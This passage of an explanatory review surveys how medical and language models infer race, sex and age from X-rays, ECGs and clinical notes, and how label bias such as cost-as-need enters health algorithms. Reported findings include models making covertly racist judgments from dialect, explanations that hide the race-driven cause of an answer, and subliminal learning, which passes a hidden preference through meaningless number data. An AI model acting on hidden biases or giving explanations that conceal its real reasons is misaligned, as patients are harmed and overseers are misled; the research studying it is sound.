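| All slides | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Diseases balanced between groups | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Skin diseases only | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The results for Asian patients show how a model can appear to recognize race when it is partly recognizing a disease. In the full data, 61% of the Asian patients had hemorrhoids, largely because of which patients one site treated. When the researchers excluded hemorrhoid cases, the AUROC for this group fell to 0.57. That figure is uncertain because only about 58 Asian patients remained, and the researchers evaluated the models on about a fifth of the data.

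The signal persisted for White and Black patients. The most informative tissue was the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, which contains the cells that make pigment. But removing the epidermis lowered the AUROC by only about 0.05, so other tissue must contain much of the same information.

Shengjia Chen, first author of the skin study, describes a much larger project in a talk abstract, covering 1.3 million slides of 25 tissue types from 274,000 Mount Sinai patients. Models predicted race, age group and sex with a mean AUROC of about 0.61, ranging from near chance in some tissues to 0.85 in others. Signals were stronger in lymph nodes, cervix, breast, uterus and skin. Harvard researchers have used cancer slides to study the separate question of whether such signals make diagnoses less accurate for some groups.

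### Heartbeat and pulse

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from several angles, called leads. In *TIBECG*, Chen and Seita (2026) trained networks to predict age and sex from ten seconds of a single lead, using 6,386 hospital recordings. Across the twelve leads, the median AUROC for sex was 0.79 and the median error for age was 11 years. Both figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers kept the best of three training runs for each part of the test data.

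They also gave a small classifier only nine scores from a diagnostic model instead of the ECG itself, one for normal rhythm and one for each of eight abnormalities. The classifier still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.67, presumably because some of these conditions are more common in one sex. So a device that sends a company only the diagnostic scores still reveals something about its owner, though less than one that sends the full recording.

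Smartwatches measure the pulse by shining light into the skin. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, pretrained a foundation model on 3.4 million ten-second segments of ECG and pulse signals. They froze this model and trained small models to predict age and sex from its embeddings. The age predictions accounted for 61% of the variation in patients' ages, and the sex predictions were more accurate than those from the other foundation models they tested.

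The pretraining may help explain this, because it rewarded the model for giving similar embeddings to recordings taken from the same person at different times. A person's sex and approximate age are the same in both recordings, so preserving them helps with that task. Liu and colleagues call the embeddings privacy-preserving because developers can share them instead of the raw signals. But anyone with the embeddings and some labeled examples could still estimate the age and sex of the people recorded.

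### Where the signal comes from

Anatomy explains much of how models can predict sex and age, but their ability to predict race is harder to explain. When Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from chest X-rays, its heat maps for women highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades. The heart also changes with age and differs between the sexes in ways doctors can measure.

Part of a race signal can come from confounders, characteristics that differ between racial groups and also affect the image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) studied heart ultrasound videos from the Stanford and Cedars-Sinai health systems. A network trained at Stanford predicted the sex of Cedars-Sinai patients with an AUROC of 0.85, but their race with only 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers then built datasets in which race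 and sex overlapped to varying degrees. The AUROC for race was 0.57 when each racial group had equal shares of men and women. It rose toward 0.84 as the datasets approached one in which every White patient was a man and every other patient was a woman, because the network could then predict race by predicting sex.

The experiment shows that a confounder can produce a race signal by itself, but sex probably contributed little to the signal in the original data. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so even a perfect record of sex would separate these groups with an AUROC of only 0.52. Balancing the sexes lowered the network's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.57.

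Illness probably matters more. In the Black group, 41% had chronic kidney disease, compared with 25% of the White group. Diagnoses alone distinguished White patients from others at Cedars-Sinai with an AUROC of 0.62. Networks trained there on a single ultrasound view scored between 0.55 and 0.63. Combining four views raised the AUROC to 0.71, so illness may not explain all of the networks' performance.

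Age and sex seem to explain only a small part of the signal that networks use to predict race from chest X-rays. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) trained a network on Stanford X-rays to predict whether patients were White, then tested it on Boston X-rays while varying how race overlapped with sex. The AUROC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 as they moved toward a test set in which every White patient was a woman and everyone else was a man. A network that mainly used male sex as a sign of being White would have scored far below 0.5 on that set. The same test with age lowered the AUROC to about 0.85. These results suggest that networks do not predict race mainly by detecting confounders, although Bachina and colleagues conclude that they may.

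Hospital staff may also take X-rays differently for different patients. Someone too ill to stand, for instance, may be X-rayed in bed, from the front instead of the back. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by Lotter, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, which found that settings such as the view contributed greatly to race prediction. Lotter also found that adjusting for these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias.

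In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced 298,827 X-rays to counts of how many pixels had each shade of gray. These counts contain no shapes, yet they predicted race with an AUROC of up to 0.77. Shades of gray depend partly on the machine's settings and partly on the body, because fat, muscle and bone absorb different amounts of radiation. To separate the two, they used images from one model of machine, with the same voltage and a narrow range of exposures. A network given the full images still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.99, so differences in these settings can't be the main reason it could do so.

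Lotter's findings and those of Burns and colleagues are compatible if an image contains several cues to a patient's race. A network can use the view when it varies between patients and other cues when it doesn't. Testing one cue at a time can therefore make each one look unimportant.

Some of the other cues may be outside the organ doctors want to examine. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of heart MRI, found that networks could still predict race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. The heat maps centered on fat under the skin and on image artifacts. For chest X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues found that the area outside the lungs was more informative than the lungs. When Sutariya and Petersen masked the area around the lungs, their probe's AUROC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.57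 on the second archive but hardly changed on the first.

The table below compares the main explanations for chest X-rays. The last column gives Δ, the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations, calculated from each AUROC with the earlier formula for bell curves.

| Information used to predict race | Source | AUROC | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Gichoya and colleagues | up to 0.55 | 0.2 |
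| Disease labels | Gichoya and colleagues | up to 0.61 | 0.4 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | Gichoya and colleagues | up to 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Counts of each shade of gray | Burns and colleagues | up to 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Full X-ray | Gichoya and colleagues | 0.94–0.99 | 2.2–3.3 |

These figures come from different sets of patients, so the comparison is rough. But even the gray-level counts separate the groups less than half as well as the full image does. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of features could be partly responsible, but they couldn't identify what else contributes.

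In their experiment with parts of the image, one ninth of an X-ray was almost as good as all of it, so the cues in different places are probably redundant. If the signal came from many independent cues scattered across the X-ray, a small part would be much less informative than the whole. Under the assumptions used earlier, for example, 200 weak features give an AUROC of 0.98, but a ninth of them give only 0.75. The redundant cues may come from something that affects the whole image, such as the composition of the body or the way the machine processes the picture.

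### What "race" means in these studies

An accurate prediction of race doesn't make race a biological category. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct that involves both how people identify themselves and how others see them. They note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Duffy and colleagues warn that studies like these could spread the false belief that races are biologically distinct, a belief that has misled medicine before.

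A network can separate two groups by combining features that each reveal little. Some of these features may have social causes. Duffy and colleagues attribute racial differences in health partly to structural racism, and an illness that is more common for that reason can change how a heart looks on a scan. Other features, such as skin pigment, are inherited traits that correlate with racial categories without defining them.

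The categories also depend on how hospitals keep records. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few. In the Stanford archive, race was unknown for 28% of patients. Chen, Verma and colleagues treated Hispanic patients as a separate group, which their models identified poorly, possibly because its members vary so much. An AUROC for race therefore measures how well a model reproduces one set of labels, and it might differ in a country that uses other categories.

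Gichoya and colleagues argue that self-reported race is still a better measure than genetic ancestry for studying discrimination. Doctors almost never know a patient's ancestry when they make a decision, so any bias must come from how they perceive the patient's race.

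## How do language models pick up demographic cues from text?

A text can reveal someone's race, sex or age without stating it, because some words are more common in text by or about one group. Language models learn to predict words from large amounts of text, and in doing so they can pick up cues from illnesses, first names, dialects and topics of conversation. People can often read these cues too, which makes them easier to trace than patterns in pixels.

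### Nursing notes without race

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at a hospital in Boston and another in New York. They deleted explicit terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", as well as New York neighborhoods and area codes that indirectly indicated race. Their best model, which treated each patient's notes as an unordered collection of words, predicted race with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

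Among the most predictive words, "sickle", "asthma" and an abbreviation for high blood pressure pointed to Black patients, who have these conditions more often. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients. Nurses should record these signs in all patients, so nurses may be missing them on darker skin, although this can't be confirmed from the notes. Among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, "demanding" was more common in notes about Black patients. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUROC in Boston was still 0.73.

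Adam and colleagues asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten notes: four that the model had classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and Adam and colleagues conclude that doctors would struggle to notice if a model used race. But the model would also have been right about half the time on these notes, so the survey doesn't show that it was better than the physicians.

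Researchers ran a simulation to test whether the remaining words could carry a bias into treatment decisions. They used real notes but invented a condition that was equally common in both races and a record of who received treatment for it. When eligible Black patients were 30 percentage points less likely to have received the treatment, a model trained on the notes recommended it to Black patients nearly 10 points less often, reproducing about a third of the bias. In the earlier arithmetic, 50 weak proxies with an AUROC of 0.84 also reproduced a third. The match may be partly luck, because that arithmetic assumed a linear regression with plenty of data.

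### Summaries and stored embeddings

Newer systems also rewrite notes, in addition to classifying them. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, write summaries of hospital stays in Boston. They trained a classifier to predict which of five racial and ethnic groups the hospital had recorded for each patient. The test data had equal numbers from each group, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 31% of the time with the model's summaries and 30% with summaries written by hospital staff. The model's summaries therefore seem to contain about as much information about a patient's race and ethnicity as the staff's do.

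A hospital might store the model's embedding of each note, for example to search for similar patients, and let staff who aren't allowed to read the notes use the embeddings. A language model computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe predicted the recorded group with about 23% accuracy from the last token's list and about 32% from the average of all the tokens' lists. Liu, Qu and colleagues suggest that averaging combines small cues from across the note. If these cues resemble those in the nursing notes, they include illnesses, family details and patterns of care.

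Instructing the model to be neutral about demographics hardly changed the accuracy for the last token, but it caused 46% of the summaries to include terms such as "race" or "racial identity".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can show that a model encodes race without showing which words are responsible. Reading the numbers in an embedding one by one doesn't help much either, because each usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts:

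1. It converts the list of numbers for a token into a much longer list, whose entries are called latents.
2. It uses the latents to rebuild the original numbers as a weighted sum.
3. Training rewards it for rebuilding them accurately while keeping nearly all the latents at zero.
4. Researchers collect the passages where a latent has its highest values and describe what they have in common.

Because only a few latents are active at once, each one tends to represent something that recurs in text, such as a place or a medical procedure. A latent's published label can still be wrong in a new setting. One was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital records it was active where doctors had replaced heart valves.

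Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents. They recorded each latent's highest value in each patient's discharge summary, then trained a probe to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or White. In both models, the most predictive latent represented references to African Americans. By itself, this "Black" latent predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

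The latent may rely largely on explicit mentions of race rather than indirect cues, even though only 4.3% of the summaries contained one. About a tenth of the patients Adam and colleagues studied in the same archive were Black. If that share holds here and every mention referred to a Black patient, the summaries of 43% of Black patients would mention race, and those mentions alone would give an AUROC of 0.72.

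The passages that activated the latent are better evidence. They included the words "Black" and "African American", and mentioned pregnancy complications that are more common in Black women. But they also mentioned cocaine use, gunshot wounds, time in prison and an altercation with the police.

### Amplifying and suppressing the latent

To test whether the latent affects what the model writes, Ahsan and Wallace increased its value while the model read summaries of 500 hospital stays. They asked the model whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a latent for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models also had to explain their answers, and none of the explanations mentioned race.

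The latent clearly affects the answers, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the amplification strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The latent also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so amplifying it may suggest violence directly, as well as changing the patient's apparent race.

They then tried setting the latent to zero to suppress it. The table shows the effect when the models invented patients with a given condition.

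| Condition | Share of invented patients who were Black | After an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the latent at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Suppression worked better than the instruction, but the right share is unclear because fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common in Black women.

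In more realistic tasks, the models read a case that described the patient as either Black or White, then judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. Setting seven to nine race-related latents to zero slightly narrowed the gap in judgments between Black and White patients in two of five tests and had no effect in the other three. Telling the models to ignore race narrowed the gap in four. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in real cases, information about race may be spread across many latents and mixed with medical information.

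### Stated race and implied race

A patient's language or country of origin can also imply their race. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) used three open models to compare such indirect cues with explicit mentions of race in hospital notes. Explicit mentions led them to neurons (individual units in the network) that make words such as "Asian" and "African" more likely, while indirect cues led them to neurons that do the same for places such as Russia, Vietnam and the Caribbean. The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly.

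When Llama had to guess a patient's race from indirect cues, it labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The other two models made 36 and 21 errors in total. Hu and colleagues then took the notes each model had misclassified and reversed the effect of selected neurons. Reversing the neurons for explicit terms eliminated each model's most common error, while reversing those for indirect cues left some instances of it. But the correct answer for all of these notes was "White", so blocking one of the two wrong answers could correct many of them without changing how the model interprets a language or country.

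*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested how stating a patient's race and sex affects the words ClinicalBERT predicts. ClinicalBERT is an older model that learned to fill in missing words in hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from such notes and changed only the description of the patient. The model gave "requested" and "agreed" a lower probability for Black patients than for White men. But in the notes themselves, "requesting" was almost twice as common for Black patients as for White patients.

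Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction from the notes. Soetan concludes that the model mostly amplifies bias instead of inheriting it, but the evidence for this is weak. If the model's differences were unrelated to those in the notes, about half would go in the opposite direction anyway, and 21 or more out of 32 would do so about 5.5% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Reversing a difference also doesn't amplify it. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of significant findings as 17 instead of 32.

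### Dialect and other cues in conversation

Chatbot users also give cues about their identity without stating it. When a model changes its answers in response to these cues, researchers call it implicit personalization.

Dialect can act as a demographic cue. A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that dialect alone could lead models to suggest harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases and less prestigious jobs. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) cite it in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. According to Soetan, the 2024 study also showed that training models to behave better suppressed overt bias without removing its source.

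A model might respond to a dialect because it associates the dialect with a race, or because the wording itself is different. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They signaled race through an explicit statement, a first name, an earlier conversation, or a translation into African American Vernacular English, such as "I done had unexplained weight loss". They also asked the models to infer the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the cue pointed to a Black user.

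| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | below 2% | below 2% |

A third model, OLMo 2, never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, but its answers to dialect prompts differed from its answers to standard English by 4% to 8%, the largest differences of the three models. Dialect can therefore affect advice even if the model doesn't identify the user's race when asked. One reason may be that the translated requests had a lower reading level, which helped predict the answers for every model and type of advice.

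The cues also gave conflicting results about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users got higher outcomes, such as a larger suggested salary, with at least one cue and lower outcomes with another. The direction of the racial gap in an audit that used only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues 32% of the time. With so many prompts, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so some of these reversals may not matter in practice. But a test based only on first names, for example, can't establish how a model treats Black users in general.

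### Topics as proxies

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from two datasets in which people had reported their age, gender and other characteristics. They added a question about benefits, health, law, politics or salary to the end of each conversation and compared the answers of three models.

The gaps between groups were small. Where suggested salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $360 and was at most $571. Suggestions in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The models also picked up little about who the users were. When Kimi K2.6, a larger model, guessed seven user characteristics from the conversations, it did better than always choosing the most common answer for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

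The conversation's topic was generally the best predictor of the advice. People who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary suggestions, and people who had discussed a job search got lower ones. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Google's Gemma 3 suggested to two users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
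| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A difference in topic adds about $180 to the difference, while a difference in group adds at most $14. Topics can still disadvantage a group, because people don't choose them at random. Younger users asked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary suggestions. The topic then acts as a proxy for age, even if the model never infers the user's age.

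Topics explain only part of the influence of demographic characteristics. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topics to their statistical models, the estimated influence typically fell by about 14%. The topic labels in one of their datasets were broad, so finer labels might explain more.

### A signal inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for a signal inside the model that tracks implicit personalization. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations that were identical except for cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration. Each conversation ended with a request for five movie recommendations. They measured the signal as

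s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖,

where A is the list of numbers that a layer computes for the last token, and the double bars denote the length of a list treated as an arrow. The layers were those that had the most influence on how the cues changed the answer.

The more the cues changed these numbers, the more the recommendations tended to change. The highest of dozens of correlations, each based on 50 pairs of conversations, was 0.87, for cues that the user was Asian in Llama 3. But the correlations for cues that the user was Black were also high, from 0.49 to 0.85 across five models and two ways of measuring the change. Cues that the user was White did not significantly change the recommendations in any model, and the correlations were weak.

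To remove the signal, the researchers averaged the differences between cued and neutral conversations to get a direction v, then subtracted the part of the model's numbers that lay along it:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v.

Setting α to 1 removes that part exactly. Setting it to 5 goes further, reversing that part and making it four times as strong. In one test with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, raising α to 5 lowered the share of movies associated with the user's race by 13 percentage points, while the same change along a random direction had almost no effect. The method often failed to isolate one characteristic. In 18 tests with two kinds of cue, it significantly reduced the targeted content in seven, and in only three of those did it leave the other kind unchanged.

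The conversations GPT-4o wrote contained a cue in every user message, whereas real conversations may contain few or none. This could explain why these results differ from the finding that models can hardly infer users' demographics. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that a cue introduces its own topic. A model might recommend a movie about Black history because the user mentioned Kwanzaa, without representing the user as Black.

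### Subliminal learning

In all these cases, something in the text correlates with a group, but a model can also acquire a preference from data with no apparent connection to it. This is called subliminal learning, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits its discovery to Cloud and colleagues in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and have it generate lists of numbers. They discard any output that isn't just numbers, then train a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. Afterward, the student names owls as its favorite animal more often.

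The numbers don't seem to contain a meaning that another reader could decode. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. If the preference passed from teacher to student through meaningful associations between animals and numbers, such as cats and their nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the teacher and student share accidental associations, which would explain why the two generally have to come from the same model.

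In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) give a geometric explanation. Suppose that acquiring the preference moved the teacher's weights a distance ε in direction d, and that training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights by u. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

‖u‖² − 2ε(u·d).

If u points even slightly in the direction of d and is small enough, this is negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher. The student can then acquire some of the teacher's preference, whatever the training data was about. Transfer can happen this way, but it isn't guaranteed.

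This argument applies to any preference, so a bias about race or sex could in principle spread the same way. There doesn't appear to be a study that shows this, though the field is new and one may exist. The closest evidence comes from Hatami and colleagues, who trained teacher models that process both images and text to prefer pictures of a certain animal, or faces with a certain feature such as a beard or headwear. The teachers then counted shapes in unrelated images and generated numbers based on the count. Student models trained on these numbers chose the teacher's preferred animal up to 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher. For the facial features, the increase was only 1 to 4 points, and most of these results were compatible with no effect. Beards and headwear correlate with sex and religion, but the researchers didn't test whether the students treated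 any demographic group differently.

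## How do biases in health records get built into a model unnoticed?

A health record reflects the care a patient received as well as the patient's health. Two equally ill people can have different records if one sees doctors less often, gets fewer tests or has a doctor who writes less down. A model trained on such records learns these differences as well as the medical patterns. If the differences affect the recorded outcomes it learns to predict, the result is label bias, a systematic error in those outcomes that differs by group.

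### From the patient to the training data

An illness usually enters the record only after the patient sees a doctor. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. The Black patients had more chronic illnesses than the White patients (an average of 1.9 compared with 1.2), but made fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 compared with 4.9) and more emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19). A model that treated outpatient visits as a sign of illness would wrongly rank the White patients as sicker on average.

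Doctors then decide whom to test. Suppose a disease affects 10% of the people in each of two groups, but doctors test 80% of the ill people in one group and 50% in the other. If the developers count everyone without a positive test as healthy, the disease will seem to affect 8% of the first group and 5% of the second. Researchers often make a similar assumption with chest X-rays. For example, Lotfinia and colleagues counted a finding as absent if the radiologist's report didn't mention it.

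A missing test can also act as a proxy for a patient's demographic group. If doctors order a test for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the presence or absence of a result alone separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.60. Velichkovska and colleagues found a weak signal of this kind in how often intensive-care staff measured vital signs.

Instruments such as pulse oximeters also introduce errors. If developers use a device that reads too high on darker skin to decide which patients have low oxygen, they will label some ill Black patients as healthy.

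Clinicians' notes matter because they serve both as inputs and as a source of labels. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, a model trained on nursing notes reproduced part of a racial gap in recorded treatment. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes a similar risk when software extracts disease labels from radiology reports in several languages and makes more mistakes in some languages than in others.

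Some people hardly appear in the data. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Native American patients account for 0.29% of the X-rays with a recorded race in the Boston archive. About 100,000 other X-rays in that archive have no recorded race, mostly because the hospital collected it only from intensive-care patients. Another archive comes from a US government research hospital, which admits only people whose illness its doctors are studying.

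### Cost as a stand-in for need

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a care-management program, which gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the program, and primary care doctors considered whether to enroll those between the 55th and 97th.

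At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poor transportation, difficulty taking time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In one randomized trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

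Leaving out race didn't prevent the bias. In the earlier arithmetic, a proxy reproduced only part of the error in the labels, but here the equal accuracy on costs suggests that the inputs reproduced nearly all of it. This may be partly because the inputs included past costs. Black patients' past costs were already low relative to their health, so the algorithm could reproduce the gap without inferring anyone's race.

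To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, again leaving out race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
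| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of these labels might seem reasonable to a developer, but predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A simulation gave an even larger effect. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original algorithm's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next candidates from each group were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. It would be hard for a real model to match this, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have that year.

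Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the program had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

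### The dispute over chest X-rays

Cost is plainly different from health, so someone could have questioned using it as the label. Labeling errors are harder to notice in an X-ray archive because the labels are the names of diseases.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three X-ray archives totaling 707,626 images, both separately and combined. They measured how often a network wrongly returned "no finding" for an X-ray that did show something, because such a patient might wait longer for care. In the Boston archive, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. The networks also wrongly flagged healthy people in these groups as ill less often, so they were skewed toward calling these patients healthy, not just less accurate for them. But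 in the government archive, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, though the test set included very few of the oldest patients.

The study tested networks typical of 2021, but the newer foundation model that Yang and colleagues studied had similar gaps. The pattern therefore isn't confined to older designs, though researchers disagree about its cause.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the gaps could come from the make-up of the data. In the Stanford archive, 9% of X-rays from Black women over 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 21% from Black women under 40. They expect a single threshold to produce different error rates in groups that differ this much.

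A difference in prevalence doesn't by itself change error rates, as the screening test in the first section showed. But it matters if the model can infer a patient's age, as chest X-ray models can. Suppose an ambiguous X-ray from a Black woman over 40 has a 30% chance of showing no disease. Based on the archive's figures, that chance would be 54% for a woman under 40 with the same signs. With a threshold of 50%, a well-calibrated model would call only the younger woman healthy. Over many such patients, it would miss a larger share of the disease in younger women even if every label were correct.

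Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, likewise argued that researchers must account for other differences between patients before attributing a gap to their group. Lotfinia and colleagues have since tested this. When they combined patients from different hospitals, the highest and lowest false-positive rates among racial groups typically differed by 21 percentage points. Within the Boston and Stanford hospitals, the gaps were 12 and 6 points. When they also compared only patients of similar age with the same X-ray view, the gap was still significant in 88 of 117 models. The make-up of the test set therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the difference.

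The remaining gap could reflect errors in the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Bernhardt and colleagues note that when the software's "no finding" labels in the Stanford archive were compared with radiologists' labels, the F1 score was as low as 0.76. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are correct; 1 is perfect.) A low score doesn't show that errors are more common in one group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) argues that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps, because radiologists' rate of disagreement was similar across groups, except by age. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that they all make. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), an earlier check of "no finding" labels found no significant difference in errors by race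 or sex, but more errors for patients over 80. Label errors are therefore a less likely explanation for the racial gaps than for the gaps in the oldest patients.

### How a model copies the errors for one group

Biased labels do more harm to a group if the model can recognize its members. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill, including 50 with only mild signs. Doctors recognize every case in group A but miss the mild ones in group B. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, use a general formula that gives the chance of an "ill" label for an image x:

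P(ill | x) = P(ill | x, A)·P(A | x) + P(ill | x, B)·P(B | x).

For an X-ray with mild signs, the label is always "ill" in group A and never in group B. The formula then reduces to P(A | x), the chance that the patient belongs to group A given the X-ray. If the X-ray gives no information about the group, every mild case gets a score of 0.5, and the doctors' errors affect both groups equally. If the group can be identified perfectly from the X-ray, mild cases score 1 in group A and 0 in group B, so the model misses the same patients the doctors missed.

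Ordinary testing won't expose this, because developers usually split one archive at random into training and test data, and both parts contain the same errors. The table compares a model that copies the doctors' errors with one that finds every case.

| | Copies the errors: A / B | Finds every case: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are really ill that it flags | 100% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
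| True-positive rate according to the recorded labels | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| False-positive rate according to the recorded labels | 0% / 0% | 0% / 5.9% |

The unfair model appears perfect, while the accurate one appears to raise false alarms in group B. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this the "biased ruler" effect.

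Bernhardt and colleagues use the same reasoning against the underdiagnosis study. The gaps it found are evidence of underdiagnosis only if the test labels are largely correct. But the training labels come from the same archives, so they must then be largely correct too, and the networks can't have learned the bias from mislabeled patients. This is a strong objection to that explanation, but a network could also underdiagnose a group for other reasons, such as that group's illnesses being harder to see.

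A test can still reveal the gap between groups when its labels contain the same error as the training labels. If doctors miss a random quarter of the ill people in group B, rather than the mild cases, a model that recognizes the group will score its members at 75% of their true chance of being ill. Someone with a 60% chance gets a score of 45% and falls below a threshold of 50%. Many of the ill people the model misses will be correctly labeled as ill, so the test will show a lower true-positive rate for group B.

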